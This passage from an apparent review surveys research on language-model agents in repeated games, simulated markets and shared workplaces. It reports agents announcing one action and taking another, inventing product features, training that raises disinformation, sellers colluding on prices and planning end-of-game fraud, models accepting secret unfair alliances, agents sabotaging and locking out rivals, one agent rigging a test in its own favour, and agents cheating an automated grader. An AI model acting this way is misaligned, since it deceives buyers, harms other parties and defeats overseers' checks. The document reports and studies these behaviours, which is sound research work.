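Making help conditional is useful in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it deters exploitation. Here it only slowed everyone down, because helpers lost nothing by helping and so could not be exploited. A small bonus largely overcame the reluctance to help. When agents earned a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, completed about 5% fewer tasks than it did without the bonus.

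## Language-model agents in repeated games

When a group empties a lake, the cause may be greed or miscalculation. Miscalculation is less likely in games with only a few possible moves. Theorists also know what a self-interested player should do in these games, so researchers can compare a language model's choices with the theory's predictions. Most of these experiments don't train the models further, so they show how models already behave when cooperation benefits them, which may differ from what they would learn from repeated play.

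### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to find out which arrangements lead self-interested models to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each of the six had instructions to maximize its own points and played against all the others and copies of itself.

Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one also takes $2 from the other. A player who names $4 when the other names $5 gets $6, rather than the $5 each would get if both named $5. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both reach $2. In the fourth, the trust game, one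 player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate, but the second player can keep all 20 and leave the investor with nothing.

When the models played each game only once, all of them except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways of changing the game:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
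- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see records of their new partner's past games.
- **Mediation:** a third party chooses for every player who delegates to it. Its plan is public, and might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, a contract might require anyone who betrays a cooperator to give that player 2 points. The betrayer then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves and voted on them.

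The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate fully.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
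| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is calculated from what each model had earned against every other model. The calculation starts with equal shares of the six models and runs for 1,000 steps. No model changes its behavior, so the average rises only because the mix of models changes. Under repetition, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored lowest, and both often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. They would have earned only 0.64 and 0.62 in the final populations, so competition had made them rare. The remaining models seldom met one that set off a cycle of retaliation, and nearly all their games ended in cooperation.

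Without any of the four arrangements, the same process lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02, because the few cooperators lost to everyone else. Competition therefore strengthened whatever behavior the rules already rewarded. This is good evidence that cooperation pays, especially since repetition works without anyone to enforce an agreement. But the calculation only chose among six existing models, so it could not produce a new one that cooperated until it could safely cheat. Because the games ended at random, the models also had no way to identify the last round.

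The calculation needs a score for each pairing of models, so it could not be done for reputation. When partners change every round, a model's earnings depend on everyone it has met and on whom they met before, so a single pairing has no separate score.

The models' stated reasons were mostly selfish. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the written reasoning. The most common justifications were maximizing one's own payoff and finding an equilibrium, so most of this cooperation looks instrumental.

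Payoffs can also be unequal even when the average is high. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than a player earns when everyone cooperates without a contract. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. This problem usually disappeared once the models that occasionally defected had become rare.

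### Do models respond to the length of the game?

A player who cooperates for gain should cooperate less as the game becomes more likely to end. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this with the usual payoffs in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, 50 times per situation. The answers give a complete strategy with a one-round memory, so the researchers could calculate how it would fare against any opponent. The prompts called the two moves L and R and avoided the language of the prisoner's dilemma.

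They then told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, equivalent to δ = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B did not respond to this information. As the end became more likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less often in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 returned to cooperation less often after mutual defection or after exploiting its partner. GPT-4o's cooperation rose and fell without a clear pattern.

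Claude always played Forgiver, which retaliates only once. A player who always defects against Forgiver alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point. This gives an expected total of 31.1 points at δ = 0.9, compared with 30 for steady cooperation, and 7.3 compared with 6 at δ = 0.5. Constant defection earns more than cooperation in any game that might end, so Claude's strategy was not an equilibrium in those games. It still came first in 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' own strategies, where partners mostly cooperated.

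Llama always played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium at all four values because none is below the threshold of 0.5. Gemini and GPT-5, the two models that adjusted in the direction theory predicts, did not play an equilibrium at any of those values. So playing an equilibrium strategy is weak evidence that a model has reasoned from the payoffs. A model may reproduce grim trigger because the strategy is famous.

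Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people also largely ignore δ, the probability that the game continues, until they gain experience with the game, which these models did not have. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9 did not affect cooperation under repetition, but theory predicts no effect there because both values are above the threshold of 0.5. Under reputation, models cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

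In Pal and colleagues' experiments, adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt had a much larger effect than changing δ. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time, which earns fewer points than cooperating in a long game against partners who retaliate. The models in CoopEval were given a similar instruction but often cooperated when games were repeated. Most of them were newer and could reason before choosing, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter.

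### The last round

A known last round is a better test of an agent's motives than a change in δ. An agent that cooperates only for future payoffs should defect in that round if it understands the game, while an agent that values cooperation itself may still cooperate.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that tested coordination or strategic reasoning, so a model's skill at games doesn't show how cooperative it will be.

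Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt specified this length. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two, as a percentage of games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
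| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games through round 9 but never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. In the human experiments Affonso cites, people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake and that Gemini cooperates strategically, as a self-interested player would in the model of Kreps and colleagues.

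This is the closest available test of whether cooperation is intrinsic or instrumental. Gemini 3 Pro's results are easier to interpret. It stopped cooperating exactly when cooperation could no longer benefit it, so its earlier cooperation was probably instrumental.

Claude Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in round 10 is harder to interpret because the larger models played only against fixed programs, once per program in each game, and some of these programs always defected. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If about 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round 10. The figure therefore suggests that the model played the last round like any other, not that it betrays a cooperative partner 43% of the time.

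One possible reason is that the model didn't consider what the last round meant. Affonso says that the experiment cannot rule this out, although the model's written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit to the end. Pal and colleagues found similar behavior in other models. In games of exactly ten rounds, four of their five models cooperated in every round with every partner. The fifth, GPT-5, defected in the last round of every game but never earlier. Full backward induction would require it to defect earlier too, whereas defecting in the last round requires only recognizing that no round follows.

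The instructions could also explain the result. Affonso planned to test prompts that gave the models explicit goals, but did not do so at scale. A model that isn't told whether points matter may default to being polite. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in every last round of one experiment by Pal and colleagues, but defected almost constantly in their other experiment, where the prompt told it to maximize its points. If one sentence in a prompt can make a model defect, its cooperation is a default and may not persist when an employer tells it to pursue profit.

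Cooperating out of habit, without calculation, is close to what people mean by decency, and many people are honest this way. The important question is whether a model would keep the habit if it noticed that it could gain by cheating. A better test would pair the model with a cooperative partner, give it a goal, and confirm that, before choosing its last move, it knew it could defect without retaliation.

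These dispositions also change between versions of a model. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size matters too. A company that upgrades an agent to a newer model can't assume the new one will treat partners the same way.

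### Announcing one action and taking another

Players in these games couldn't lie, because they didn't talk. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, added conversation to six games for groups of five. Each round had three steps:

1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would say.
2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn.
3. Each agent privately chose its actual action.

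Afterward, each agent saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, so it could always see when another had broken its announcement. Each agent also rated how much it trusted each of the others. The agents were told to maximize their own outcome, and they played ten rounds.

In groups of identical models, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
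|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (weakest link) | 97% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 62% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10% (shared fishing lake) | 99% (crowded bar) |

In the weakest link game, each agent's reward rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with its own effort. An agent that misleads the others about its effort may cause them to waste theirs or reduce it, so it has little to gain. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each earns 3 points. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each. If all order the expensive dish, each earns 2. Every diner wants the others to order the cheap dish, whatever it plans to order itself, so the others have no reason to believe what it says about its plans.

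Most broken announcements were planned. In the settings where they were most frequent, over 90% matched a private plan to say one thing and do another. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice. It usually changed its plan after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how a model actually decides. The prompt also asked for the action and the announcement as separate items, which may have suggested that they could differ.

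Broken announcements sometimes became rarer over the ten rounds. In the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. In a public goods game, the rate fell from near 100% to below 10% for both Claude and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 90% or more in the diner's dilemma and rose from 10% to over 30% in the volunteer's dilemma. Repetition and perfect detection were therefore not enough to make the models truthful. Once nobody believes an announcement, a false one deceives nobody and doesn't reduce trust any further.

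Truthfulness also didn't ensure cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, both ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned 2 points. In the first round, about 90% of the agents falsely announced the cheap dish. By the fourth, all of them announced the expensive one, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points each.

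But Llama did badly with other models. When one Llama agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma, it averaged 0.82 points a round and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These scores are consistent with the others always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as non-binding. Llama ordered the cheap dish when the majority announced it, but the majority then ordered the expensive one. Llama's score fell further, to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude, when it heard all four announcements before making its own. The losses began in the first round and continued through the tenth, although Llama could see after every round that the others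 had not ordered what they announced. The gap was much smaller in the other games, where believing an announcement gives others less opportunity to profit.

### Reputation and gossip

Reputation was the least effective of the four arrangements CoopEval tested, although the paper proves that it can sustain full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Because a good record brought no extra cooperation, an agent gained little by protecting it.

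Cooperation was lower when agents changed partners. Two agents who meet repeatedly can settle a dispute between themselves, but when partners change, everyone who later meets either agent has to judge who was at fault. Several models also had defection rates between 50% and 100% in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions. Cooperation was also lower when the models had a record of whom a partner had faced, although this should help them recognize justified punishment. The extra information possibly confused them. Uncertainty about others' intentions appeared in the written reasoning for 58% of decisions.

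In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of language-model agents play a donor game, in which one player gives up resources so that another gains more. The game ran over several generations, and the strategies of successful agents influenced the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. But Zhu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) that the game had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium, and that the agents had centralized access to information about others' interactions.

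Zhu and colleagues replaced the central record with gossip. In their donation game, each pair of players meets only once, and only those two see whether the donor helped. The recipient then sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Future donors can read these messages. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation when the discount factor is at least c/b, the same threshold as Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 and tested eight models, one at a time. The table shows how often five of them helped.

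| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never helped without gossip. Even with gossip, they mostly refused to help when the game had a known end. DeepSeek's reasoning model helped more as the discount factor rose. The four models cooperated roughly when, in theory, a selfish player should, which again suggests that their cooperation was instrumental. Some of the chat models, including GPT-4o Mini, helped even when they had nothing to gain.

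When an outsider never helped anyone, reasoning models criticized it in 92% of encounters, and other agents then mostly refused to help it. In another version, donors could report on their own conduct and lie about it. DeepSeek's reasoning model always helped and always reported truthfully, and o4-mini did both over 90% of the time. They wrote in their reasoning that the recipient could expose a false report. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their own earnings.

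Reputation produced much better results here than in CoopEval, probably in part because a message can include a judgment as well as a fact, so the next donor learns how others view a refusal. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a 1 or a 0 and didn't say what the numbers meant, cooperation fell sharply for most models. The leading eight norms also depend on shared standards. Another difference is that CoopEval mixed six models in games where both players moved at once, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested each model separately, with donors and recipients taking turns. Zhu and colleagues' prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium. Without this explanation, DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini cooperated just as well, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2 cooperated less.

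The gossip was also easier to trust than it might be in other settings, because recipients had little reason to lie about donors they would never meet again and didn't compete with. Cooperation continued even though some messages were false, but it might not if agents could gain by damaging a rival's reputation.

### When a longer memory hurts

Reciprocity requires some memory. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much is useful by varying how many past rounds agents could see. Seven open-weight models played CoopEval's four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The agents had instructions to aim for long-term reward and knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The table shows how often agents cooperated in four of the 28 model-game combinations.

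| Model and game | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A little memory usually increased cooperation a great deal. In the public goods game, six of the seven models cooperated in at most about 11% of rounds when they could see no history. But in 18 of the 28 combinations, cooperation declined as the visible history grew beyond a few rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more. *Coopshift* had also found that longer memory reduced cooperation, especially after fine-tuning. CoopEval showed its agents only three past rounds, so its results for repetition may reflect a memory length close to the best for cooperation.

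The theory of repeated games doesn't predict this decline, because a player with a longer record can still ignore old events. The models seem to have had trouble doing so. With an 80-round window, one defection stays in the prompt for 80 rounds, along with every retaliation it provoked. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by keeping the 80-round window and replacing all but the last two rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the models had reacted to the record's contents rather than its length.

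Longer memory in some agents also hurt the agents with short memory. When a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw two past rounds played the trust game with one that saw 80, the agent with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often. In three-player groups, replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones lowered the whole group's earnings.

Reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered immediately, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, it cooperated in only 7% of rounds in its hardest game. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. In the gossip experiments, however, reasoning models seemed to use their reasoning to identify the benefits of a good reputation. Reasoning can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on whether it focuses mainly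 on future gains or past defections.

To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned just to cooperate rather than to reason ahead. Since the model played only copies of itself, the experiment can't show whether the model would still defend itself against a partner that exploited it.

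## Language models competing in markets and sharing workplaces

In most of the games described so far, the researchers set the payoff for each move. In a market, a seller's earnings depend on what buyers believe, and sellers can gain by cooperating with each other against buyers. Experiments with language models in simulated markets and workplaces test both effects.

### Training for audience approval

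In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material.

1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people read both, write down their thoughts and choose one. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, each with a different biography.
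3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose.

In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in both ways. Each trained model then competed with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct.

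Their headline results pair a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first number in each pair is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored, so 6.3% means it won 56.3% of the choices. The second is a relative increase in a rate that was low to begin with. In sales and elections, the two numbers come from different training runs, whereas the table pairs results from the same run.

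| Task | Model and training | Choices won | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Elections | Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
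| Social media | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27, out of 1,024. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much larger, from about 17 posts to 49. "Disinformation" here means any number that the source did not contain, so a post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80 counted.

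Deception did not always increase with success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive without selling any better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive. Still, misconduct increased in most runs. Training also made Llama's sales pitches more persuasive to people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 56% of the pairs El and Zou showed them.

Each simulated reader saw two messages and made one choice, with no source material to check claims against and no record of the sender. In one example, a trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. A buyer who chose that case would never find out, and the model would lose nothing. Like the bidding contests of Ying and colleagues, the experiment removes the conditions under which honesty is supposed to benefit an agent. It is evidence of what models learn from competition when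 those conditions are missing, but it doesn't test whether restoring them would make models more honest. El and Zou suggest that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication.

No independent team seems to have replicated the experiment. The closest thing is El and Zou's own second version, which described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as much extra approval on average as before. Deceptive marketing again rose, by an average of 18%, but social media disinformation rose by 9% instead of 71%, and election disinformation did not change on average. Models can evidently learn to please an audience without inventing more numbers, and the sales result looks more robust than the disinformation results.

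### When a lie can cost the seller

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a market that punishes lying. Language models ran 30 competing shops and wrote their own listings, knowing only some of each product's true features. They were told to be honest, but under pressure to win sales they invented 63–80% of the features they added. When language-model buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, they picked the false one at least 80% of the time.

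Deceived buyers could complain, and complaints lowered a shop's rating and therefore its sales. Some satisfied buyers also complained by mistake, and the platform could not tell the two apart because it never learned which claims were true. Yang and colleagues therefore had it tolerate the rate of complaints that honest shops also receive, and penalize only the excess:

loss of rating = c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − tolerated rate).

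Here r is the shop's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated shops, because buyers examine those shops' claims less closely. Yang and colleagues set λ to about 3.6, so a shop with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with the lowest rating. Honest shops kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a constant penalty that applied from the first complaint.

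The penalty alone hardly changed what the shops wrote. They lied much less only when a drop in rating also came with a note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider anything that might have reduced them. When the shops kept this lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without the memory, they went back to lying once their ratings recovered.

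Yang and colleagues interpret this as shops being honest out of self-interest, because shops that could lie without losing sales kept lying. But those shops never received the note. In a version where the note appeared every round, shops became more honest even when lying didn't lose them sales, so the note's wording may partly explain the increase in honesty. The models also received no further training. An agent trained on its long-run sales might learn without a note that lying loses customers.

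*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied another weakness of ratings in a market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item, $1 on a low-quality item and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality after the purchase and rated the seller. When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans, all said they intended to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating would no longer matter. In 63% of cases, sellers also planned to return under a new identity.

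The researchers then let sellers who advertised high quality stake an $8 deposit on the claim. A seller lost the deposit if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and it was false. A lie backed by a deposit therefore earned $6 if nobody challenged it and lost $2 if somebody did. Honest high-quality sales earned $4, so lying about a staked item earned less on average if buyers challenged more than a quarter of the lies. Counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about 32% because buyers bought more.

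A deposit works like the refund promise in the theory of costly signals and, unlike a rating, deters lying as strongly in the last round as in the first. But when the researchers told the sellers that competitors had started a price war, counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without them. With five runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

Reputation had even less effect in a market where customers could not judge the service they received. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play experts who diagnose a customer's problem, choose a treatment and set a price, much like Ely and Välimäki's mechanic. An expert could do too little, do too much, or charge for work it had not done. Over 16 rounds, the experts kept cheating whether or not customers could recognize them from earlier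 rounds. Customers mostly chose the cheapest expert, without considering which prices gave an expert a reason to cheat.

Both sides knew when the game would end, so in theory reputation should not have helped. Yet in an earlier experiment with the same design, it had helped people more reliably than it helped these agents. Repeated dealing did not make fraud rare in this market, but instructing the expert agents to value the total earnings of both sides did.

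### Cooperation that raises prices

Sellers often compete with the same few rivals for years, and such long relationships support cooperation. Suppose two shops buy an item for $10 and sell it to 100 customers, who will pay up to $20 and always choose the cheaper shop. If both shops charge $20, each earns $500 a round. A shop that charges a cent less wins every customer and earns almost $1,000, but a price war then pushes both prices down to $10 and profits to zero.

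This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with R = 500, T close to 1,000 and P = 0, so the shops can keep the price at $20 if δ is at least 0.5. With more shops, each gets a smaller share of the customers, so the minimum δ rises. For n shops it is 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.67 for three shops and 0.88 for eight. While the shops cooperate, their customers pay $1,000 more per round than they would under competition.

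In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple Q-learning programs could learn to set prices above the competitive level, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. The programs did not need to communicate, and nobody had designed them to collude. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), this work made algorithmic collusion a subject of heated debate.

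*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of real markets in Germany where two petrol stations competed. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. One would expect this if high prices depend on how the two programs respond to each other.

Language models can reach agreements much faster, because they have already learned what a price war is. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing experiments with three to eight agents. All of them bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

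When Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that showed all listings. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers of identical goods also end up with the same price when they compete. A shared price well above cost would suggest collusion, but Anthropic gives no price levels for these runs. Agents can also divide a market without messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found that language-model firms with memory came to specialize in different goods, which let them avoid competing.

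Theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more firms, yet Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight. One reason may be that copies of a model think alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a piece of their work. Agents that make the same choices can settle on a price without negotiating. Real competitors may differ more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which collusion is harder to sustain when some firms are less patient than others, because the impatient firms have more reason to undercut the others.

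Similarity can hurt the agents. When Anthropic's agents could talk to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward.

### Private channels and secret alliances

Agents may also collude when their task gives them no reason to compete. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited 19 models in tasks where all agents share one goal, such as dividing up work or transferring patients between hospitals. They gave two of the agents a private channel without suggesting any use for it. They measured whether the pair's choices benefited the pair at the group's expense, and had another model judge the pair's messages.

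Most of the models showed some tendency to collude, though the behavior could be mild. In one example from the paper, an agent privately messages another to say which task it is claiming and suggest what the other should take. Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but often did not act on the plan. An auditor would therefore overestimate the harm by reading only the messages, and miss the attempts by looking only at actions.

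Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, made the choice more explicit. They offered agents in two four-player games a secret advantage, either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints shared with that player. They told the agents that this was unfair to the other players, and an agent could refuse without penalty. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. Many accepted even though they acknowledged the unfairness in their explanations.

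Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. Both changed their answer when the offer described the same tools without calling them unfair. Qwen then accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Claude had also originally refused two tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its refusals don't show that it recognized collusion.

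The models' instructions to win explain only part of this. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed those instructions, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still always accepted the channel. All eight open models answered as before.

The researchers then let four small models use the tools in two games, a version of Cleanup and a bluffing game in which allies could share their hands and leave each other's bluffs unchallenged. Members of an alliance earned persistently more than the players outside it. Their reliability as partners to each other hurt everyone else. A player might reasonably consider secret alliances part of the game, so high acceptance there may not carry over to work with real victims.

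### Agents with conflicting assignments

Cooperation is harder when agents have incompatible goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model worked on the same software for four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language and started with no information about the others.

Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents locked each other out of their accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as someone else's. Each agent could see that its work kept disappearing and could retaliate, as players can in a repeated game. But retaliation made the conflict worse, because each agent mistook the others' attempts to do their jobs for attacks.

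How the conflict ended depended on the model. Across 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut out the rest or the conflict never ended. Agents that made peace had usually realized that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" and said its peers had acted with integrity.

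More capable agents weren't reliably more peaceful. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before negotiating. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the dispute with a performance test. One agent privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up their users' assignments.

Anthropic points out that AI agents start out without a good name to protect, can't take a dispute to a judge, and don't work with others who will recall how they behaved. An agent could therefore gain from a truce by ending a fight that was wasting its time, but it could not expect better treatment in later dealings. The truces may reflect a disposition that Mythos 5 acquired in training, or a sensible judgment that nobody could win. An experiment in which one agent could win safely and secretly would help distinguish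 these explanations.

### Reporting cheats and helping them

A Google DeepMind study provides evidence on whether language models punish cheats without being told to. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that 100 Gemini agents worked together on 71 mathematical conjectures. They could post on a public board, message each other and study every accepted solution in a shared library. The agents were told not to cheat and that the system would detect cheating, but only the automatic grader enforced the rule.

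The agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them found a way to cheat. Eventually 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter acted against the cheating by auditing others' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints. So at least some models will punish misconduct when they can see it.

The punishment came too late to protect the results, because no unsolved problems remained 27 minutes after the cheating began. Everyone could see the cheating in the shared library, which helped honest agents find the cheaters but also let other agents copy them. Visibility supports honesty only if cheaters lose more from being exposed than imitators gain from copying them. Here, agents could get credit for cheating immediately, while complaints went through a system with no clear way to act on them.

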